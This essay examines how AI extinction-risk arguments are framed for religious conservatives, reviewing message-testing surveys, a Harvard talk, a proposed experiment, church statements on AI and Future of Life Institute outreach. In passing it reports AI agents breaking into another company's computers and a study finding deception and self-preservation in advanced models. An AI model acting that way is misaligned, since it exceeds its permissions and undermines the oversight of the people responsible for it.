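*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant AI test. Its four authors want the public to demand regulation of AI. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise people on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue that campaigners should talk about harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to children, because talk of extinction has not produced a movement.

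A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose instead of rating everything as very important.

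Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates this when it says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics".

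A ranking like this shows which message people prefer, but the message in last place may still persuade them. The survey had no group that read only an extinction message before answering questions about AI, and no group that read nothing. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that came first may not lead many people to write to Congress.

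Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could also pull down a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a message in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist did very poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that other wordings might do better. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious motive to belittle it. But Seismic, a campaign group, had already published a report emphasising everyday concerns, so it has an interest in finding that this strategy works.

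Extinction messages did better in an experiment with a different design. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned 10,800 people across three studies to see different headlines about AI. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, which fits the Seismic result. But headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. An extinction message can therefore have an effect even if people find another subject more pressing.

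The best message for religious conservatives depends on which of the three kinds of resistance an advocate wants to overcome. A message about chatbots and children might win support for strict rules without changing anyone's mind about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over harm to children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of extinction. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. A congregation that had heard only about chatbots would have little reason to object if the campaign stopped at age limits.

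They argue that extinction messages are weak because reminders of death make people defensive, a claim from terror management theory, but they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. This explanation may also fit religious people less well, because Lifshin's first two studies suggest that people who believe in an immortal soul may be less defensive.

Neither AI study can settle this. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss differences by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by religion. None of their themes was religious, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were secular too. It is hard to find any published experiment that tests an argument about AI extinction risk made in religious terms.

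### A talk at Harvard

A live talk is closer to what an advocate would do in a church than an online survey is. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a live talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

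Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of just one range among the seven that respondents could choose from. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 gave a higher estimate after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

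The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for the increase to 96% after the talk.

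The sample was also self-selected a second time, because it included only people who filled in both questionnaires. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first. If those 40 people's estimates had fallen by about 14 points on average by the time they left, the overall gain would disappear. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, and one of the paper's two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured.

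The most interesting result for outreach is that, of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Most churchgoers have presumably heard little about the subject too, but these 15 had sought out the talk. A Sunday congregation would be a much better test because it comes for other reasons. An advertised Wednesday-evening church lecture on AI and extinction would draw people who sought it out, as the Harvard talk did. Kestin and Soares asked about occupation and prior knowledge but not about religion, so their results cannot show whether believers reacted differently.

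### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether religious arguments work, and whether they need a religious speaker, by randomly assigning religious conservatives to watch one of four short videos. Each video would pair a religious or secular argument with a religious or secular speaker.

| | Religious argument | Secular argument |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | A pastor from the viewer's own tradition argues from the image of God and the duty not to kill through carelessness | The same pastor argues from expert warnings and the lack of reliable controls |
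| Outsider | An AI researcher with no religion makes the pastor's religious argument | The same researcher makes the secular argument |

All four videos should reach the same conclusion and ask for the same policy. Several pastors and several researchers should record each version, because otherwise the result may only reflect one speaker's personal appeal. A fifth group would watch an unrelated video as a baseline.

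The researchers should measure religion and politics a week or two before showing the video, so that the questions don't prime people for it. They should also ask then whether God would let humanity die out. People who say he would not are the hardest to persuade of extinction risk, and one version of the religious video could address them directly by saying that God is in control and expects people to act. After the video, participants would answer separate questions about their worry over AI, their belief that it could cause extinction, and their support for specific laws. They could also be given a chance to act, for example by writing to a senator. The researchers would repeat the questions four to six weeks later.

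The sample would need to be large. Suppose that 50% of those who hear the secular argument support a law, and the researchers want to detect an increase to 55% among those who hear the religious one. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the number of people needed on each side is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

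Both speakers deliver both arguments, so each comparison can use all four groups. That means the study needs 780 people per video, or 3,120 in total. A comparison group of 1,560 brings the total to 4,680, and if a quarter of the participants drop out before the second questionnaire, the researchers must start with about 6,240. If religious conservatives make up a fifth of adults, the researchers would have to screen about 31,000 people to find that many.

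If the researchers also ask about AI before the video, they can adjust for each person's initial views. This cuts the required sample by about half when answers before and after the video correlate at 0.7.

Some questions would still require very large samples. An advocate might want to know whether having a pastor deliver the message helps a religious argument more than a secular one. Detecting a five-point difference between those two gains takes about 12,500 people across the four video groups, before any such adjustment. The effects may also be smaller than five points. The average for climate messages is 2.3 points, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 7,200 people on each side of the comparison. Many of the moral reframing studies had only around 700 participants each, which helps to explain why their results disagree.

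Chen (2026) crossed message frames with sources of information and party affiliation in a dissertation on the environment, so the basic design has been used before. Running the experiment in real churches would be more convincing than running it online, but harder, because researchers would have to assign whole congregations to a talk. Members of one church tend to think alike, so each extra person from the same church adds less information. With 50 people per church and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' opinions, the required sample would rise from 3,120 participants to about 10,800, spread over more than 200 churches.

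## What religious leaders and institutions say about AI

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but many religious leaders have spoken publicly about AI on their own initiative. Unlike a poll respondent, a bishop who writes about AI chooses his subject, so the dangers he names are evidence of what he thinks matters and what he expects his church to accept. His omissions are harder to interpret. A leader who writes only about chatbots and children may think extinction is impossible, may never have heard the argument, or may have been writing for parents.

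These statements also differ in authority. The Catholic Church expects its members to take an encyclical seriously even if it defines no new dogma. A Southern Baptist resolution records what the delegates at one meeting voted for, and no congregation has to follow it.

### Catholic statements

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 25 May 2026. It has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to LaPresse (2026). Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending workers. He also presented it in person, which popes usually leave to a cardinal.

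Leo stresses the danger of dehumanisation. In a passage quoted in a Mint column, he warns against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means", a temptation he compares to the Tower of Babel. Perfectly obedient machines could create such a future, for example if employers used them to treat workers as interchangeable parts. The extinction argument is about machines that do not obey, so a Catholic could agree with Leo about dehumanisation and still have no opinion on premise 3, that humans could lose control.

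Leo also called for robust regulation and has said AI is humanity's biggest challenge today, according to AP's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*. An advocate could fairly quote both statements to a Catholic audience, but would mislead them by suggesting that Leo was talking about extinction.

Leo's objection may go further than a safety researcher's. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a magazine essay, contrasts his view with Silicon Valley's hopes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that AI will speed up medicine enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want. Leo counsels humility and warns against seeking transcendence by earthly means. On this reading, he would have reason to object to some uses of superintelligence even if it were completely safe. Many safety researchers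 would not, since they want to build it eventually, but only once it is safe.

The Vatican has heard from people who worry about losing control of AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside Leo at the launch, and Palladium reports that the company had sought the Church's advice on the moral "constitution" for its models. But the Church does not accept everything its visitors tell it. The Mint column mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its views on whether AI could be conscious.

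The Vatican came closer to addressing mass death in July 2026, when it hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo. Participants signed a declaration called "Humanity at the Threshold", and the organisers presented the gathering as a way of putting the encyclical into practice, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). But hosting a meeting commits the Church to less than teaching a doctrine does, and the fear that AI could help start a nuclear war does not depend on superintelligence.

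The American bishops have begun to act on the encyclical. At their meeting in November 2026, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley, introduced a task force that will lobby for "clear guardrails", monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise on its use by young people. The bishops also updated their investment rules, which now exclude companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. That wording is broad enough to cover a company that risks everyone's lives, but the related commitments AP reports concern workers displaced by automation and the online exploitation of children.

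The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) has also published ten steps for keeping AI at the service of humanity. They include protecting children, promoting the dignity of work, defending truth, protecting privacy, building international cooperation and ensuring that humans are responsible for decisions.

The conference's president, Archbishop Paul Coakley, called AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence" and said it is "ours to guide and correct". Someone who thinks AI is only a faint reflection may doubt premise 1, and someone who assumes humans can always correct it has already rejected premise 3. Coakley was probably making a point about human dignity, not a technical forecast. Cantú said in a video that the bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly. An advocate who can explain the technical case may find them more open than their statements suggest.

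### Evangelical and Southern Baptist statements

The National Association of Evangelicals, which represents about forty denominations, issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, according to Mint. Its lobbying record gives a good idea of its priorities. On a policy page from 2025, the National Association of Evangelicals starts from the image of God and describes three efforts:

- It opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.
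- It welcomed a law requiring online platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images, and followed a bill to protect minors online.
- It joined other religious groups in asking Congress to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, addiction or exploitation.

None of these is about extinction. But the first is relevant to premise 5 because it shows a conservative religious body defending governments' power to regulate AI. The same page recommends the association's podcast with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns against building superintelligence. So the association has at least let its members hear from someone who believes the extinction argument.

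Walter Kim, the association's president, writes about AI in broader terms. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), originally an opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, welcomes the technology's opportunities but warns that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". An advocate could use that sentence to introduce a talk about either teenagers and chatbots or superintelligence.

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have a longer record of addressing AI. In 2019 the denomination's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which more than 70 leaders signed, according to Baptist Press (2026). In *The Gospel of AI*, Thacker (2019) called it the most prominent treatment of the subject by American evangelicals. He worked for the commission, so he was not neutral, but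 few other evangelical bodies had said anything about AI by then.

The 2019 statement covers privacy, sexuality, war, work and public policy in twelve articles. The signatories denied that technology should ever usurp the dominion God gave to humans. They also denied that AI is worthy of "man's hope, worship, or love". *Evangelicals Flip Out Over Medical AI*, a hostile post on the blog Joe.My.God., quoted that line and much else from the statement.

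The last article, on the future of AI, comes closest to the extinction argument. The signatories accept that AI will far surpass many human abilities, which is most of premise 1. But they say they do not fear what is to come, because nothing humans create can thwart God's plan of redemption or replace humanity as the bearers of his image. According to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, they also said that Christians must not fear the future.

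This article is a formal version of "God would not allow it", and more than 70 evangelical leaders signed it before most people had heard of the extinction argument. It does not rule out a disaster that leaves survivors, but an advocate who tells a Southern Baptist audience that AI could end humanity should expect someone to know the article or share its reasoning.

In 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted what Baptist Press describes as the first denominational statement on AI. They wanted to approach AI with hope in God's final victory, without embracing it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear. They also asked government and industry leaders to develop and regulate it with the utmost care. This request does not mention strict limits on superintelligence, but it is compatible with them.

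More recent Southern Baptist guidance has mostly dealt with church life. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Southern Baptist leaders issued in June, urges ministers to pursue wisdom, champion human dignity and oppose deception. In CBN News' *AI Starting to Replace Christian Community and Spirit-Led Sermon Prep*, RaShan Frost, the commission's research director, said he worries about suicides, sexual behaviour and rage linked to chatbots, and about pastors who let a machine come between them and the Holy Spirit when preparing sermons.

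State conventions have also addressed AI. Alabama Baptists adopted four resolutions at their meeting on 17 and 18 November 2026, including one about AI, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) reported that the convention's board of missions was reminding believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

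### Other churches and faiths

Mint reports that the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August 2026, probably the AI and Church Summit held in Nashville from 24 to 27 August on the theme of "Human Agency". More than 500 church leaders debated the technology's merits, according to United Methodist News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* (2026). Participants also came from the United Methodist, Episcopal and Evangelical Lutheran churches. All four denominations, including the Evangelical Lutherans despite their name, are mainline, and their leaders tend to be theologically and politically liberal. The summit therefore shows that churches are interested in AI but is little evidence of what religious conservatives think.

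The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is a better guide to religious conservatives, since its members are among the most reliably conservative Americans. Gerrit Gong, one of its Twelve Apostles, spoke at an AI summit in Athens the day after Pope Leo published his encyclical. He introduced studies that found systematic religious bias in AI systems and called for people from many traditions to test models continuously. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith in* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI to have a "moral compass". He also said that people, "and not any technology", must take responsibility for charting the future. In earlier church guidance, Gong said that AI cannot replace revelation.

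Gong wants AI to have a moral compass, which is close to what alignment researchers want. He thinks AI will not fulfil its potential until people make it "as morally good as we make it powerful". A researcher would add that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, which is premise 2. Gong seems to think it depends mainly on developers' effort and good intentions.

Christian and Jewish leaders issued a joint statement at an earlier summit in Rome, in October 2025. They asked for AI that preserves human dignity, prevents harm and stays under human control, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The National Association of Evangelicals lists the statement's five principles, which participants in Athens reaffirmed, as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. In Athens, Rabbi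 Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies also raised the problem that a few people hold most of the power over AI.

Muslim leaders are less visible in this record. The best-known example is Abdallah bin Bayyah, a prominent scholar of Islamic law, who signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023 alongside a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The document sets out principles such as transparency, impartiality and reliability. His signature suggests that a conservative Muslim jurist can endorse rules for AI, but it doesn't show whether he accepts the extinction argument.

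### Dignity, work and children before extinction

| Statement | Main concerns | On human control or humanity's survival | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026 | Dehumanisation, a future without God | Compares the temptation to Babel | Robust regulation |
| US Catholic bishops, 2026 | Jobs, young people, dignity | Humans must be responsible for decisions | Legal guardrails, ethical investment, international cooperation |
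| National Association of Evangelicals, 2025 | Sexual images, harmful chatbots | Not among its three campaigns | State regulation, protection of minors |
| Evangelical Statement of Principles, 2019 | False worship, loss of human dominion | Nothing humans make can supplant them | Human moral authority over technology |
| Brentwood Statement, 2026 | Deception, integrity in ministry | People are responsible for how they develop and use AI | Wisdom and honesty from ministers |
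| Gong, 2026 | Religious bias | People, not technology, must chart the future | Moral design, continuous testing |
| Rome joint statement, 2025 | Dignity, harm | AI must remain under human control | Five ethical principles |

Almost all of these documents mention human dignity, usually near the beginning. Children and work come up repeatedly in the ones that call for laws. Idolatry is most prominent in the evangelical statements, but concern about it also underlies the Latter-day Saint warning about revelation. Only the 2019 statement gives a clear answer on whether AI could displace humanity, and the answer is reassuring.

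The pattern also appears outside the United States. Two scholars who addressed evangelical theologians in South Korea in October 2026 recommended embodied community and a renewed account of human worth, according to Christian Daily International's *South Korean theologians say AI and brain technology push churches* (2026). In Britain, Chris Goswami, founder of the AI Christian Partnership, thinks supporting people whose jobs AI disrupts may be the biggest pastoral task of the next two to five years. He told Christian Today that his group had tried out its AI guidelines with ten churches from four denominations (*‘We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit*).

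The silence about extinction is partly due to timing, since several of these documents were written before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers and loss of control became front-page news. But the American bishops met that November and still put workers, young people and dignity first.

Practical reasons probably matter more. Churches have little to say about machine intelligence, but they have taught about work, sex and children for centuries, and pastors hear about problems in these areas from their members. A joint statement also has to satisfy every signatory, and "protect children" is much easier to agree on than a forecast. Religious leaders could focus on these problems for such reasons without ever having considered and rejected the risk of extinction.

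A more serious difficulty for advocates is how many of these leaders describe AI. The Alabama board calls it a tool. Christian Today's *Evangelicals consider AI’s role in the Great Commission* reports on a briefing from the Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical network, which calls AI "neither savior nor threat in itself" and says its value depends on how God's people govern and use it. People who think of AI as a tool assume it has no aims of its own and look for danger in the user, so they don't consider premise 2.

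Most demands by religious leaders and institutions for human control of AI are about what people *should* do. They hold, for example, that a judge should not leave a sentence to software, or a doctor a diagnosis. This can look like agreement with safety researchers, who worry instead about whether people *can* control a machine that plans better than they do. An advocate can still use the demand, because it has consequences that religious leaders may not have considered. If AI must remain under human control, and nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, then nobody should build one yet. A signatory of the Rome statement could accept this argument without changing any religious belief. The dispute would be about whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, which is a technical question.

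### Whether leaders speak for their members

Counting statements exaggerates how many people are behind them. Kim, who runs an association that lobbies on AI, signed the Rome statement, reaffirmed it in Athens, wrote the Wall Street Journal opinion piece and supplied a quotation for the Mint column. Gong and Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, also attended both summits, and Moore helped write a 2025 letter from evangelicals to President Trump about AI. The American Security Foundation organised both summits. The summits and much of what followed are therefore closer to one source of evidence than to several.

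The public record probably overstates how interested the average pastor is in AI, because pastors who find the subject silly are unlikely to travel to Athens or draft a resolution about it.

Members can ignore their leaders, as many conservative Catholics did when Pope Francis wrote about climate change. Members may also already worry about extinction from AI while their leaders avoid the subject, since the leader of a national body has to protect its unity. Only a survey of members could show which is more common.

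### Russell Moore and Joseph Hutchinson

Individual writers and preachers can be blunter than committees. Russell Moore, a columnist at Christianity Today, ran the Southern Baptist ethics commission when it published the 2019 statement. In May 2026 he welcomed Leo's encyclical mainly for what it implied about human nature. In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, Moore (2026) wrote that "the very meaning of the soul" was at stake.

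By September his subject was loss of control. The headline of Moore (2026), *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, separates whether AI executives are likeable from whether they are right. The subheading raises the question of why no one cares that the heads of the most influential companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control. This is very different from telling Christians not to fear the future. It is also a good approach for readers who dislike Silicon Valley, since they don't have to trust anyone there. A company boss who admits that he may lose control of his product is, at least on the face of it, speaking against his own interest.

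Moore's influence over religious conservatives has limits. He left the Southern Baptist Convention in 2021 after disputes over race and the denomination's handling of sexual abuse, and he has long been one of Trump's best-known evangelical critics. Readers who stopped listening to him over Trump may not trust him about AI either.

Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, is closer to the stereotype. His church has about 150 members. In a sermon that Mint describes, he connected AI with the Book of Revelation and told the congregation that "AI wants to be God". He thinks AI's surveillance powers would serve the ruler foretold in Revelation.

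Hutchinson preached the sermon because members of his congregation kept asking him about AI. He says their anxiety about it exceeds any he has heard in about 50 years of preaching, including fears about war and the economy. This is only one small church, but its members wanted to hear about AI and did not dismiss the subject by trusting God to sort everything out.

Hutchinson agrees with Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down on AI and risk letting China get ahead, and he hopes AI will cure diseases. He says that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", but that it bothers him for people who are not ready. He expects the rapture, when Christ will take believers out of the world before the worst begins. Someone who believes this would naturally try to convert their neighbours rather than press for political action.

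So Hutchinson is easy to convince that AI is worrying, but hard to convince that people should act to prevent disaster. His stated reason for not slowing down is competition with China, which many people who have never read the Bible also give, so his position shouldn't be blamed entirely on Revelation. An advocate might do better to talk to him about a verifiable agreement with China than about the timing of the tribulation.

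### Religious criticism of AI doom

Some religious commentators think the warnings are exaggerated. After an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and ministers for their views. Five of them gave quite different answers in *AI takeover*, published in September 2026.

Gavin Merrifield, who heads the organisation Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about AI companies' calls for caution, which began just as their investments and share prices looked shaky. On this view the warnings are partly marketing, because saying a product could destroy the world makes it sound very powerful. But Merrifield granted that AI "potentially endangers much", and pointed out that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years. His suspicion does not apply to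 them, because they had no shares to sell.

John Wyatt, a member of Goswami's partnership, thought human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that increasingly powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. He appears to reject premise 4 and to see human wickedness as a bigger danger than machines with aims of their own. He could still support much of what safety advocates want, such as strict security and independent testing.

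David Watts, a biophysicist, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". The extinction argument requires only that superintelligence be possible, so someone could agree with him and still be worried. He also argued that robots need electricity and humans do not, since humanity survived for millennia without it. That is true of the species, but billions of people now depend on electricity for food and clean water, and a capable machine would presumably protect its own power supply. Finally, Watts suggested that rival superintelligent factions would probably end up in a kind of mutually assured destruction. He offered this as a reason for doubt, but such a conflict could kill people too.

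The other two drew on the Bible. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, compared AI to the Tower of Babel and found hope in the story because it shows God's continuing plans for humanity. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, also began with Babel, which he read as a story about people using technology to seek fame and security without God. He then complained about hype from companies raising money to build a utopia and from politicians and media "fearful of Armageddon".

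Only one of the five, Jackson, came close to saying that God would prevent the worst. The others made arguments about motives, engineering and hype, as secular sceptics do. The newspaper chose mostly scientists, so the five are not typical of British churchgoers. But an advocate who prepared only a theological reply would have had little to say to Merrifield, Wyatt or Watts.

Wilkinson's remark points to a criticism beyond the charge of hype, that AI doom is a rival to the biblical apocalypse. In the AI story, a creator makes a being in his own image, the being rebels, and the story ends in either paradise or destruction. A Christian may conclude that people who gave up the Bible have retold its story with a machine as the main character. Mint reports that the religious overtones of the industry's language make some believers wonder whether they can trust it.

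The resemblance is a fair reason to ask whether the story appeals to people because it is familiar, but it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the New York Times used Old Testament language to describe a real danger, writing that the technology had "sowed the whirlwind".

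## What outreach to faith organisations has done

AI safety groups contributed to some of the religious statements about AI. Since 2024 they have published essays by believers, paid for conferences and courses, and helped to circulate a letter from evangelical leaders. These programmes have produced many events, signatures and teaching materials, and organisers usually publish the counts. Advocates ultimately want to change people's minds, legislators' votes and the law, but hardly anyone has tried to find out whether the programmes have done so. That would require surveying the audience or tracing a decision back to its causes.

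### The Future of Life Institute's religious programme

The most active organisation is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It is best known for a 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced training for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Dawn.

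The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* explains why the institute approached believers. The institute estimates that 84% of the world's population subscribes to a traditional religion, and complains that people with "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" are making the decisions about AI. The project began with four guest essays by Hindu, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim writers, published between May and September 2024. The essays offered positive visions, as the institute had requested. The Muslim writer wanted individuals and communities to keep the option of refusing AI. The Catholic writer wanted designers to respect religious freedom and remember that objective moral truths exist. Readers could support both of these aims without believing that AI might kill anyone.

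The Future of Life Institute also interviewed Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest, for its podcast. The conversation lasts well over an hour, of which about 11 minutes are on superintelligence, according to the institute's list of topics. Essays and podcasts on the institute's own channels presumably reach people who already follow it, a group likely to include few Alabama Baptists.

It has since worked more closely with churches. It employs a US faith liaison, Brian Boyd, and in June 2026 it brought religious leaders, computer scientists and policy specialists to Washington for two days to discuss the Pope's encyclical.

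### Grants to religious groups

The programme spends mainly on grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which closed in February 2026, offered between $30,000 and $300,000 per project and up to $1.5 million in total. The institute chose sixteen projects, so the average grant was about $94,000 if it spent the full amount.

Several of the projects are aimed at religious conservatives:

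- The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will cover the theologically sound use of AI in a podcast, a women's conference and training for ministry leaders.
- A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI.
- Another project will teach American evangelical churches about AI's capabilities and risks in small groups.
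- New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington to celebrate the encyclical.
- A Latter-day Saint project will support a conference and start a multifaith AI council in Utah.

Others will work with Muslims in Pakistan, the Middle East and North Africa, with Hindus in India, and with Orthodox Christians.

The institute suggested eight themes, including work, religious liberty, the protection of vulnerable people and "Replacement / Extinction". None of the sixteen project summaries mentions extinction. The closest is a project for Presbyterian and other clergy that will cover subjects "from child safety to existential questions", though in a church setting the latter may well mean questions about the meaning of life.

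However, the institute required every applicant to propose red lines, things that nobody should do with AI. Each group could choose its own, but the institute gave the example of refusing to build smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. A church can adopt that red line because it objects to playing God or because it fears for jobs. The programme therefore seems better designed to win support for limits on AI than to spread the belief that AI could cause extinction.

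The institute barred recipients from using the money for lobbying and gave priority to projects that could show impact within a year. Since it planned to choose the winners in May 2026, most of the results are not due until 2027. Applicants could ask for money to poll believers about AI, but none of the summaries describes a poll.

The institute also made larger individual grants. It recommended $174,000 for the Faith Matters Foundation to support Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records $550,000 for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project run by a research group on marriage and child well-being. The group is not a religious body, but its grant equals more than a third of the budget for all sixteen religious projects.

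The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* accuses the institute of using these payments to buy access to congregations, and suggests that believers are "simply the most politically useful audience left to capture". It also claims that groups get the money only if they adopt the institute's agenda. This is overstated, since applicants wrote their own red lines, but the institute decided whom to fund, and a church that wanted superintelligence sooner would presumably have got nothing. Even if the accusation is unfair, some members of a congregation may trust their pastor less on AI once they learn that a secular campaign paid for his course.

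### An article for Adventists

William Jones, who works on the institute's Futures programme, wrote an article for *Liberty*, a Seventh-day Adventist magazine about religious freedom, and an Adventist news site reposted it. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) is a good example of tailoring a message to its audience. It begins with subjects that churchgoers already associate with AI, such as the fake picture of the Pope in a puffy coat and pastors wondering whether they may use ChatGPT to write sermons. It then turns to the men who run the AI companies and what Jones calls their strange ideas.

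Jones raises extinction briefly in the second paragraph, where he quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of "lights out for all of us" and says that the machines Dario Amodei of Anthropic longs for could kill everyone. He later mentions that a prominent computer scientist is open to a "successor species" replacing humans. He does not explain how any of this would happen.

Most of the article is about other things. Jones attacks transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to improve on human nature) as a pseudo-religion that has no place for the image of God. He describes teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. He warns that AI could endanger religious freedom and that future systems may lead people astray in ways that resemble "the figures of apocalyptic prophecy".

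Jones's appeal to Adventists is skilful. Adventists expect Christ to return soon, and many read Revelation 13 as a warning that a government will one day dictate how people worship. A warning that a secular elite could use AI to control belief fits that fear much better than a warning about a machine seeking computing power. But the same reading could make the danger seem foretold and therefore unstoppable, which Jones does not address.

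Jones argues only briefly for premise 3, loss of control. He says superhuman autonomous systems "would be, by nature, uncontrollable", footnoting a news story about OpenAI's plans, and later cites a RAND study that found warning signs such as deception and self-preservation in advanced models. He gives no argument for premise 4 and no reply to "God would not allow it". A reader could finish the article supporting the licensing, safety standards and liability he recommends without forming any view on extinction. That is a sensible choice if he mainly wants laws. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they thought of the article.

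### The 2025 letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, published an open letter to President Trump. Both were well placed to get his attention. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Moore, who founded a public relations firm, served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign.

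In the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they asked only that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, so that people of faith and ethicists could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They said America must win the AI race and they did not want to slow the technology down. But they wrote that the country should develop tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, and "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control."

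That sentence, taken seriously, rules out what the leading companies are trying to build, but Moore and Rodriguez did not ask Trump to ban it. They also did not explain how America could win a race to build machines they thought nobody should build. They raised extinction by citing Altman's remark that AI might end the world but would create some great companies first.

They also used providence as a reason to act. They told Trump that God had made him the world's leader for this moment, and that he was in office for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from Esther 4:14, where Mordecai urges Queen Esther to plead for the lives of the Jews. He tells her that if she keeps silent, deliverance will come from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. Mordecai is sure his people will survive and still thinks Esther must act. An advocate would need a believer in divine control to accept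 a similar view.

Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists, according to Perrigo's TIME article *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, and the institute has the text on its website. Like the letter, the institute's own campaigns distinguish useful tools from uncontrollable machines. None of this shows who drafted the letter, and Moore and Rodriguez may simply have agreed with the institute.

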